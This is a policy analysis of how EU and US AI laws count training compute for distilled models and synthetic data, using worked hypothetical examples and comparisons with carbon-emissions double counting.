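The AI Act applies its systemic-risk threshold to a model's cumulative training compute. A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts toward the total. The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 give more detail. According to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

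The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes no new counting rule.

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the guideline figure is 10²³ FLOP, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether the model poses systemic risk, the developer counts cumulative compute, which includes generating training data. A small student model with 9 × 10²² FLOP of its own training and 3 × 10²² FLOP of data generation would stay below the general-purpose figure, although its cumulative total is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

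The European Commission's general rule is that the cumulative total includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also addresses particular cases.

| Compute spent on | Treatment | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | counted | 119 |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | counted | 120 |
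| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | counted | 121 |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | left out | 122 |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | left out | 122 |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | left out | 122 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | left out | 122 |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | left out | 122 |
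| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | left out | 122 |

The Commission notes that the list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

For the imaginary student model, these rules give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because the developer kept the dataset private, the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to run the teacher counts, as does the compute for drafts that were never used to train the student. The 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher does not count.

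The rules are much stricter about reusing a model's weights than about training on its outputs. If the developer had fine-tuned the teacher itself with another 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would have been 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training a new student on the teacher's text gives a total about a third as large. This makes some sense, since a model that starts from another's weights begins with everything that model learned, while a student may absorb only part of it. But two products of similar ability could end up with very different totals.

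The clauses fit distillation from probabilities less neatly, because the teacher processes every token without generating any text. The exclusion covers only the compute used to train the parent, and the general rule would seem to count the compute used to run it as a teacher. For a teacher three times the student's size, that would double the student's pre-training figure.

### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

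The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, counted compute for activities that directly feed into training, such as synthetic data generation, but not for research and test runs before the main pre-training run. It had no exclusion for parent models used in distillation or for publicly available synthetic data.

The draft also had a passage on bought data that is missing from the final text. There, the Commission acknowledged that a developer may be unable to calculate the compute behind data from someone else's model, particularly if it does not know how many outputs the supplier rejected. The Commission would have accepted a reasonable estimate if the developer documented its method. Under the final guidelines, developers can rely only on the general 30 per cent margin.

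That margin may be too narrow for a buyer. Suppose a supplier delivers 5 trillion tokens from a teacher that uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Generating the data took 10²⁵ FLOP if the supplier kept every draft, 4 × 10²⁵ if it kept one in four, and 10²⁶ if it kept one in ten. The student's total would then be 8 × 10²⁵, 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reported the middle figure, the true total could be more than 50 per cent higher.

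Distillation also complicates the timing of notification. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the draft, the Commission expected developers to estimate pre-training compute before the run began, because pre-training still made up the vast majority of the total. A student model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of data generation would fall below 10²⁵ in that estimate but exceed it in total. The draft covered such cases by requiring developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total compute.

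Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about how developers count compute.

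### What the American texts count

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general model trained on broad data, that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with text dated 22 July, has almost the same definition. Neither text mentions teacher models or synthetic data.

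Read literally, both texts give the imaginary student 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. But both list what the count "includes", which can leave room for other items. A regulator could argue that generating a dataset for a particular model is part of the computing power used to train it, which would put the student over the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer could reply that the EU had already named synthetic data generation in its recital, and that American legislators chose a different list.

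The FRONTIER Act also has a wording problem. Its count includes any "substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model, but the bill defines that phrase in terms of changes to how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, which takes no training compute. The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, and those criteria could resolve the problem.

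The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds over time, while regulators' limited capacity to assess models is a reason to raise them. If distillation lets developers build stronger student models with less compute of their own, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover those models.

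New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. With chips that rent for $2 an hour and perform 35 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, training would cost about $111 million for the imaginary student and $476 million for its teacher, so the student would be covered under the distillation rule.

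Under this clause, a regulator needs to know only that the teacher was above the threshold and that the student learned from it. It does not have to add the teacher's compute to the student's, and it can ignore students that cost very little to train. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording is best treated as a template for drafting.

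### Whether to count the teacher's training

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, make the fullest case for counting the compute used to train teacher models. They want developers to count all the compute they use upstream of the finished system, however far removed it is from the final training run. Otherwise, they argue, a developer can use a lot of compute to train a teacher, use much less to train a student on its outputs, and report only the student's compute. They call this the distillation loophole.

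One example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million does not include the compute used to train R1. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, so the teacher must have been an earlier version of R1. Counting the compute used to train teacher models would therefore require a record of which version of one model taught which version of another.

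Casper and colleagues criticise an earlier brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for allowing this loophole. They say the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches of development. The two groups have different interests. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, while the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, funds two of the three authors and employs the third.

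Casper and colleagues also compare their principles with the Commission's April draft guidelines, which they cite in support of counting teacher models. The final guidelines exclude the parent model's training, so on this point the Commission is now closer to the Forum than to Casper and colleagues.

The Commission gives no reason for excluding distillation parents, but there are several good ones. The developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher, especially if it belongs to another company. A teacher may also serve millions of customers, and counting all of its training compute toward each student would treat it as if it existed only for that student. A university that spent 10²² FLOP on a small student would have a total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the student learned from the imaginary teacher, and would take on duties meant for the largest companies. Busbridge and colleagues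 also found that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, so adding the teacher's total might make compute a worse predictor of what the student can do.

The main counterargument is that a developer can hide the teacher model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a teacher that is never sold. The developer could then sell a student trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on data that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate. The total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other criteria, but it would first have to notice the model.

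Phi-4's pre-training and data generation together took an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Counting the training of its teacher, GPT-4o, would put Phi-4 over the threshold if that training used more than about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute.

Casper and colleagues are less clear about a teacher model that another firm owns. Their principle covers compute that the developer itself incurs, including through purchases. A company that buys answers from another firm's model pays to run that model, but the other firm paid to train it, perhaps years earlier. On a strict reading, a developer with its own teacher would count 4.1 × 10²⁶, while a developer that bought the same data would count 1.1 × 10²⁶. This would give developers a reason to buy from a competitor instead of building in-house, and any developer that could pay by the token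 could use the loophole.

Erben and colleagues start by counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, then exclude some of it based on set criteria. One test is whether the training data depends on the current model. It clearly did for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, because its practice games reflected its strength at the time and nobody could have prepared them in advance. By contrast, the imaginary teacher generated its 20 trillion tokens without any input from the student. Applying the test strictly would exclude them and give a total of 7 × 10²⁵.

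The test has the advantage of treating a finished synthetic dataset like any other dataset, such as a library of books, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. Its weakness is that developers can often choose which model generates the data. The compute counts if a student model generates its own practice answers during reinforcement learning, but not if a sister model generates similar answers beforehand.

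### Public data and open models

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for text collected from the web, because a developer that gathers ten trillion tokens cannot tell which pages a chatbot wrote or calculate the compute used to generate them.

The reason does not hold for a dataset that the developer generated itself, because the developer has the logs and knows exactly how much compute it used. Yet if the imaginary developer published its 20 trillion tokens, its student's total under the guidelines would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The clause does not specify how long the data must have been public, or whether publication after training is enough.

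Publishing the data would let competitors train on it too, which makes the clause less attractive as a loophole for a leading company. Researchers would benefit from the openness. A company whose advantage lies in something other than its data, perhaps its customers or chips, might still publish to use the loophole.

Casper and colleagues propose a wider exemption that covers any open resource a developer obtains for free, including models as well as data. They argue that records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent. They also argue that everyone already has access to the capabilities these resources provide, so counting them does little to help a regulator identify new capabilities.

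They add an exception to stop developers from escaping the count by publishing their own work. If the developer released the resource within about six months before it began developing the new model, a regulator could still require the developer to count it. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave its own pre-training out of the count. Their definition of a developer includes formal partnerships, so two companies could not agree to do this for each other.

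If the imaginary developer had published the teacher's weights and the dataset three months before starting on the student, the total would remain 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Publishing them seven months before would reduce the total to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If another company had published the teacher's weights and the developer had run the teacher itself to make a private dataset, the developer would count the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

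New flagship models can appear several times a year, so the exception's six-month delay would deter most developers from timing their releases around the count. It would not stop a large company from releasing a strong open model every few months and using the older ones as teachers whose training compute would not count. The exemption also does not suit a compute cap, because the chips performed the same operations whether or not the resulting model was open.

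A developer may also build on an open model that is already above the threshold. Casper and colleagues leave regulators to decide how to treat this case, but point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill had a second threshold for further work on a model it already covered. This resembles New York's distillation clause, except that the developer builds on the model's weights instead of its outputs.

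### Discarded data, failed experiments and safety work

The Commission counts the compute used to generate samples that a developer later rejects. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have chosen the ten without generating the rest. Compute used for a failed experiment in synthetic data generation does not count if the developer discards the results.

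In practice, it is hard to tell which of the two rules applies. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of data, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and trains on the one that works best. If the other nine are rejected samples, the developer counts 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they are failed experiments, it counts 4 × 10²⁴. The difference of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is one batch less than the amount by which the imaginary student exceeds 7 × 10²⁵. A developer could also lower its count by testing batches separately and recording each rejected batch as a failed experiment.

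The general exclusion of research is easier to defend. An experiment may improve several later models or none, so any division of its compute among them would be arbitrary. Counting every experiment might also lead companies to run fewer of them, including safety experiments. But the exclusion leaves most of a developer's research compute uncounted. On the imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips, the experiments used more compute than the finished model.

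Casper and colleagues would include discarded branches. Counting the cluster's abandoned run would raise that model's total from 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to at least 3.3 × 10²⁶. They accept that it is often unclear whether basic research belongs to a particular model. For such cases, they propose itemised reports in which developers describe each activity, show the calculation and justify any omissions.

Excluding reward models and other auxiliary models raises the same objection as excluding teachers, on a smaller scale. If the reward model is small, leaving it out saves paperwork and makes the count only slightly less accurate. But a developer can adapt a large model to do the scoring, and the excluded compute could then exceed the compute used to train the student.

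Recalculating intermediate results adds nothing to what the model learns, which is a fair reason to exclude it from the count. But a developer that calculates compute from hardware use then has to estimate the repeated work and subtract it. Casper and colleagues would count it, along with the multiplications by zero that some training methods produce, because every subtraction gives developers another chance to reduce the total.

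Casper and colleagues want to exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Counting it could discourage developers from doing it. The Commission's guidelines leave out evaluations and red-teaming but would appear to count refusal training, because it changes the model's parameters. The amount of compute is probably small. If a quarter of the imaginary student's post-training were safety work, the exemption would remove 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 4 per cent of the student's own training. A developer would have to show that the work did not also improve the model, which Casper and colleagues admit is difficult because companies can present ordinary improvements as safety measures.

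### One student under each rule

The table applies the rules and proposals to the same student model. Unless the first column states otherwise, the developer trained the teacher itself and kept both the teacher and the dataset private.

| Rule or proposal | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, read literally | left out | left out | 7 × 10²⁵ |
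| RAISE Act, 2025 wording | left out | left out, but its size matters | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues describe it | left out | left out | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Erben and colleagues' data test, applied strictly | left out | left out | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| European Commission, dataset published | left out | left out | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| European Commission | counted | left out | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
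| Casper and colleagues, another company's open teacher | counted | left out | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Casper and colleagues | counted | counted | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

At the EU's current threshold of 10²⁵, the student is covered whichever of these counts is used. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because they think the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. At 10²⁶, whether the student is covered would depend on the counting rule, and the developer could take it out of the presumption by publishing a dataset.

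Casper and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for compute and spending, either of which could trigger duties. Human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of it. The spending threshold does not depend on counting operations. A developer that bought 20 trillion tokens at a hypothetical price of $4 per million would have an $80 million invoice, even if it did not know how many operations had produced them.

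The FRONTIER Act sets both financial and compute requirements for a "large frontier developer", and a company must meet all of them. It needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and it must have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A company that spent billions on teacher outputs but kept each of its own models below 10²⁶ would not meet the definition.

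Counting rules matter even more under a cap. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting training to 10²⁷ FLOP. His method counts every computation that could have affected the result, tracing back through the data and the models that produced it and stopping where a person has substantially changed the input. The student's total would be 4.1 × 10²⁶, within the limit. But if a developer used this student to teach another, and kept repeating the process, the total would grow with each generation until some model exceeded the limit, even though every individual run was far below it.

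The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 with a much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The imaginary student's own training would exceed that limit. Whether a teacher's compute counts would matter for smaller models that learn from systems built before the agreement. A student with 5 × 10²³ FLOP of its own could comply only if the teacher's training did not count.

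## Where the same compute is counted twice

If a regulator counts the teacher's training, the imaginary student has a lineage total of 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A second student of the same teacher would have a similar total, and both totals would include the same 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of computation. Each total correctly describes one model, but adding them would count the shared computation twice. Scope 3 figures overlap in the same way, and carbon accountants accept the overlap for some purposes but not others.

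### Which overlaps carbon accountants accept

The GHG Protocol defines every Scope 3 emission as someone else's direct emission. If a haulage firm carries goods from a manufacturer to a retailer, the emissions from its lorries belong in its Scope 1. The manufacturer and the retailer may both report the same emissions in Scope 3, because each has some influence over how the goods travel.

A company must not count the same tonne twice in its own inventory, though. If an activity could fall into two Scope 3 categories, GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* advises the company to report it once and explain where. Rabobank's *Double checking double counting* (2024), a study by the Dutch bank's research department, sorts possible overlaps into five types. The last column of the table gives a compute counterpart for each.

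| Overlap in carbon accounts | Acceptable? | Compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One company counts a tonne in two of its own scopes | no | A developer enters the same job as both direct and rented compute |
| Two companies count a tonne in Scope 1, or both count it in Scope 2 | no | A cloud company and its tenant both enter a job as direct compute |
| One company's Scope 1 is another's Scope 3 | yes | A teacher's owner enters its training as direct compute, and a student's developer enters it as upstream compute |
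| Two companies count a tonne in Scope 3 | yes | Two developers enter the same teacher as upstream compute |
| One company counts a tonne twice in its own Scope 3 | no | A developer enters the same teacher twice for one student |

The overlaps are accepted so that every company can report its whole supply chain. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, showed why such overlaps are unavoidable. They were responding to draft standards for the ecological footprint, which measures the land needed to support an activity. The drafters wanted companies as well as populations to have footprints, the footprints within a country to add up to the national figure, and each footprint to cover a product's full life cycle. Lenzen and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, only two of these three requirements can hold at once.

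One example is a supply chain for food in a glass jar, with invented figures. Each participant supplies only the next one and reports its own land use plus all land use upstream.

| Participant | Land used on site (hectares) | Footprint reported (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Glassmaker | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Container manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.6 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Final consumer | 0 | 8.8 |
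| Sum | 8.8 | 42.6 |

The reported footprints add up to about 4.8 times the land used, mostly because the mine's 8 hectares appear five times. If a wholesaler that used no land of its own joined the chain between the food manufacturer and the consumer, it would also report 8.8 hectares, and the sum would rise to 51.4 hectares. The overlap therefore depends partly on how many companies are in the chain.

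A compute ledger has the same three options. If every developer reports only what its own chips executed, the figures sum to the total compute used, but they leave out each model's history. If every developer reports lineage totals, the figures include that history but count some compute more than once. A regulator could also assign all compute to final models, meaning those that people use and that teach no other model. That would include the history without double counting, provided the regulator divided each teacher's compute among its students. But if a company trained a very large teacher and used it only to produce students, the teacher's total would be zero.

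### How large the overlap is

MSCI, which sells data to investors, has estimated the overlap for roughly 12,000 real companies. It multiplies a portfolio's summed emissions by about 0.205 to get closer to the true footprint, which implies that the raw sum is about 4.9 times the true footprint. The glass jar figure is similar only by coincidence, since Lenzen and colleagues invented theirs.

MSCI's factor is based on the assumption of a closed system, in which every Scope 3 emission of one company is the Scope 1 emission of another. Swisscanto, an asset manager, makes the same assumption but would extend the method to emissions from outside the corporate sector. The exhaust from a private car, for example, counts towards the carmaker's Scope 3 but not towards any company's Scope 1. The factor is also an average from one vendor's data, so it could be far off for a particular group of companies.

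Rabobank found a much smaller overlap because it looked only at double counting within a single bank's report. A bank counts its borrowers' emissions in its own Scope 3. If it lends to both a food processor and a supermarket that sells the processor's products, it may count the processor's emissions twice. In Rabobank's model, a bank that finances 10 per cent of each of 163 Dutch industries double counts 6 per cent of the emissions. A bank that finances half of the 18 food and farming industries also double counts 6 per cent, even though it finances only a third as much revenue. The overlap grows with the bank's share of the economy and with the amount of trade between its borrowers. Rabobank suggests that banks leave the overlap in their figures and report its percentage alongside, so that the whole sector uses one method.

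The overlap in banks' and investors' reports may soon grow. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report on draft changes, includes a proposal to require investors to count the Scope 3 emissions of the companies they invest in. The current standard recommends this only where those emissions are relevant.

AI development looks more like Rabobank's second bank than its first. A few companies train most of the large models, and each is likely to use its own older models to train newer ones. A regulator that added up the models' lineage totals would probably count much of the same compute more than once.

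Even the lines for owned and rented chips overlap if a regulator adds them across companies. EDHEC Climate Institute points out that adding Scopes 1 and 2 across a portfolio counts electricity twice when the portfolio includes both the power company and its customers. In a compute ledger, the chip owner and the renter both count a rented job, so the world's total compute is the sum of the direct lines alone.

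### Five students of one teacher

Suppose the imaginary teacher, whose training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, teaches five students instead of one. It writes a separate dataset for each student, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP per dataset, and training each student takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares the FLOP the chips performed with the FLOP counted in the six models' lineage totals.

| Work | Compute performed (FLOP) | Lineage totals that include it | Sum across lineage totals (FLOP) |
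|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Writing five datasets | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 each | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Training five students | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 each | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Total | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | | 2.35 × 10²⁷ |

The lineage totals add up to about 2.8 times the physical compute. All of the excess, 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from counting the teacher's training once in the teacher's own total and again in each student's.

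For any number of students, let T be the compute for training the teacher, S the compute for writing one student's data and training that student, and n the number of students. Then:

Physical compute = T + n × S

Sum of lineage totals = T + n × (T + S)

The sum exceeds the physical compute by n × T. In the example, T is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and S is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the sum is 1.7 times the physical compute with one student and 3.4 times with twenty. The ratio stays below 1 + T/S, or about 3.7, however many students there are. This limit is much higher when the students are small, and would be 31 if each needed only 10²⁵ FLOP.

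The European Commission's rules avoid the overlap in this example because they leave out the training of a distillation teacher. They count 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for each student and 3 × 10²⁶ for the teacher, for a total of exactly 8.5 × 10²⁶. A literal reading of SB 53 gives 6.5 × 10²⁶, which is too low because no model's total includes the compute used to generate the datasets.

If all five students trained on the same private dataset, the Commission's figures would add up to more than the compute used. The chips would generate the data only once and so perform 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but each student's total would still be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the sum would remain 8.5 × 10²⁶.

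### Datasets with many buyers

In carbon accounting, a supplier with many customers causes less double counting than a long chain of companies. If ten carmakers each buy a tenth of a mill's steel, each records a tenth of the mill's emissions, so together they record them once. *Sharing responsibility along the supply chain* (Centre for Integrated Sustainability Analysis, University of Sydney, 2024) describes the same principle, in which a company passes emissions on to customers in proportion to how much each buys.

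Buyers of a dataset each get all of it instead of dividing it up in this way. If a company sells the imaginary teacher's 20 trillion tokens to ten developers, each would enter 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for writing the data. Their entries would total 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the chips did the work only once. If the developers also counted the teacher's training, the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute performed. The overlap in compute accounts can therefore grow with the number of customers as well as with the length of the chain.

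A data broker would also count the same compute again if it recorded in its own ledger the upstream compute of the data it resold, just as adding a wholesaler raised the total in the glass-jar example. A steel trader adds an entry in the same way, but it can sell each ton of steel to only one buyer, while a broker can sell the same data to many.

### Shared base models

Several products can also start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's owner adapts the teacher itself into five products, using 10²⁵ FLOP for each. If each product's total includes the compute used to produce the weights, it comes to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The five products and the original model then add up to 1.85 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although the chips performed only 3.5 × 10²⁶. The sum is 5.3 times too high, a larger error than with the five distilled students, because adapting a model takes little new compute.

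Casper and colleagues note that two such products will often, but not always, behave alike, and that applying the same requirements to each may be impractical. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but leave the details to others. For the five products, a family total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶, with no compute counted twice. A family would be harder to define when the products belong to different companies, as happens when many developers adapt one open model.

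A family total also hides differences between the products. One adaptation might make the model better at writing malicious code, while another only changes its tone. A regulator could use the family total to decide whether the threshold applies, then consider which products need separate tests.

### Models that teach each other

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which Casper and colleagues use to illustrate the distillation loophole, may have been trained on each other's outputs. If a ledger identified the models only by name, V3's total would include R1's, which would include V3's, and the calculation would never end.

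The loop disappears if the ledger records each version separately, because a model can be trained only on the output of a model that already exists. If the early R1's answers were added to V3's training only after pre-training, they did not affect V3's base model, and the early R1 does not belong in the released R1's lineage.

Even without a loop, adding up the parents' totals can give the wrong figure for a single model. Suppose a developer has two lines of models, A and B. Each new version starts from the weights of the previous version in its line and is trained on data from the latest version in the other line. Every version takes 10²⁵ FLOP of its own, and the compute for generating data is small enough to ignore.

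| Version, in order of training | Parents | Own compute plus parents' totals (10²⁵ FLOP) | Each run once (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | A1 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | A1, B1 | 4 | 3 |
| B2 | B1, A2 | 7 | 4 |
| A3 | A2, B2 | 12 | 5 |
| B3 | B2, A3 | 20 | 6 |

The first total for A2 includes A1 twice, once as a parent and once as part of B1's history. The error grows with each version because the parents' totals already contain earlier errors. The first method gives A3 a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶, although the whole history behind it took only 5 × 10²⁵.

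Carbon accountants do not accept this type of overlap, the last in Rabobank's list. To avoid it, a developer has to list the individual training runs behind a model, remove duplicates and add up the rest. The parent models' totals are not enough, because a buyer that receives only a total from each of two suppliers can't tell whether both used the same base model.

### Thresholds and caps

A threshold applies to the compute behind one model, so the five students' totals can overlap, as long as each total includes every run only once.

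Counting the same emissions twice can help when comparing companies. EDHEC Climate Institute cites a 2021 comparison of Apple and Samsung Electronics, in which Apple's Scope 1 and 2 emissions per dollar of revenue were about 200 times lower. Apple outsourced all its manufacturing, while Samsung did most of its own. When the comparison included Scope 3, the gap shrank to a low two-digit percentage. A developer that buys training data generated by another company's teacher model can likewise appear to use far less compute than one that trains its own teacher, when upstream compute is left out.

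An economic argument also supports charging several companies for the same emission. *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting* (2013) models supply chains in which several firms can influence the same emissions. In one scenario, a government allocates the emissions among the firms and taxes each on its share. In the other, a leading firm offsets the whole chain's emissions and recovers some of the cost from the others through contracts. In both cases, the firms make the best level of effort only if their allocations add up to more than the actual emissions, even when the tax equals the true social cost of carbon.

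Suppose a tonne of emissions does $100 of harm, and two firms can each remove one tonne from a shared process by spending $60. Both should do it. If each firm pays a $100-per-tonne tax on half the emissions, removing a tonne saves it only $50, so neither acts. Both act if each pays the tax on all the emissions, because removing a tonne then saves each firm $100. Safety duties could follow the same reasoning. The owner of a teacher model and the developer of its student model can each make the student safer, so a regulator may want both to have full duties for the same compute.

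Under a worldwide cap, the regulator has to count each operation exactly once, which is simplest to do at the chip that runs it.

Emissions trading works this way. The European Union's scheme limits total emissions from the power plants and factories it covers, and each operator must hand over one allowance for every tonne its site emits. If the scheme covered the power plant, steelmaker and carmaker in the earlier example, they would need 1,000, 4,000 and 300 allowances. The steelmaker would hand over none for the power plant's emissions, although it would pay part of the cost of the plant's allowances through the price of electricity.

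If the scheme used full inventories instead, the three companies would need 11,600 allowances for 5,300 tonnes of emissions. If only 5,300 allowances were available and every figure shrank in proportion, the companies would have to cut their real emissions to about 2,400 tonnes.

A worldwide compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have the same problem. If the regulator counted physical compute, developers could train the teacher and six students, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it added up lineage totals, they could train the teacher and only one student, because a second would bring the sum to 1.12 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

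Multiplying the cap by 2.8 to allow for the overlap would not fix this, because a model trained from scratch with no student models has no overlap. Its developer could use the full 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one run. MSCI's factor has the same limitation, since an average correction suits only a group whose overlap is close to the average.

The two counts also differ in when they include the teacher's compute. If developers train the teacher in one year and the five students in the next, a yearly cap on physical compute would apply to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year and 5.5 × 10²⁶ in the second. Lineage totals would count the teacher's compute again in any year when someone trained another student on its output.

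A cap on a single run is more like a threshold because it applies to one model at a time, so a regulator can include the teacher's compute without double counting. Under a cap on one developer's total, the count depends on who trains the students. If the developer trains all five itself, its total should include the teacher once. If five companies each train one, each company's total can include the teacher, but the regulator can't add those totals to check a worldwide limit.

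Double counting also matters when a reduction is worth money. The GHG Protocol accepts overlapping Scope 3 figures for reporting and for tracking progress towards a company's own target. When a reduction earns credit or payment, the Protocol tells companies to agree by contract who owns it. The Centre for Integrated Sustainability Analysis warns that companies in a complex supply chain could otherwise claim or sell the same reduction several times. Under a tradable compute cap, a developer that left reserved chips idle and the cloud company that owned them might both try to sell the unused allowance, although only one could be entitled to it.

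GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) criticises companies' reliance on a single emissions figure, arguing that no one figure works well for holding them accountable, tracking their performance, evaluating risk and recognising their efforts to reduce emissions all at once. The five students show that compute also needs at least two figures, a physical total and a lineage total for each model. Regulators can add up the physical totals across developers, but they should not add up the lineage totals.

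### Compute that can be used again

The comparison with carbon is weakest when one teacher model has several student models. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount however many companies report it, so counting it more than once is purely a bookkeeping error that overstates the harm.

The teacher's 3 × 10²⁶ operations also happened only once, but their effects can appear in every student. A piece of steel can go into only one car, and a steelmaker cannot make next year's steel from last year's emissions. But a trained model does not wear out, and its owner can copy it to any number of data centres. A cap that took effect tomorrow would not count the compute already used to train existing teachers, although developers could still train students on their output.

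Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could train three separate models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, the teacher and six students with separate datasets, or the teacher and nine students that share one dataset. All three plans comply, but they produce three, seven and ten models respectively. The difference would be larger with smaller students. Pre-training and data generation for phi-4 took an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 7 × 10²⁶ left after training the teacher would be enough for about 700 models like phi-4.

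The lineage totals do not solve this problem, because they overstate what each student gains. If Busbridge and colleagues' results hold for the imaginary student, it should predict text better than an ordinary model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and worse than one trained with 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are far apart, and neither is a reliable guide to the student's abilities.

Adding up the five students' totals makes the exaggeration worse. The students learned from the same teacher, so their abilities probably overlap a lot, and together they are not equivalent to one model trained with 2.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Five students may still increase some risks, because five companies would control a capable model instead of one, and each could release its model or fail to protect it from theft.

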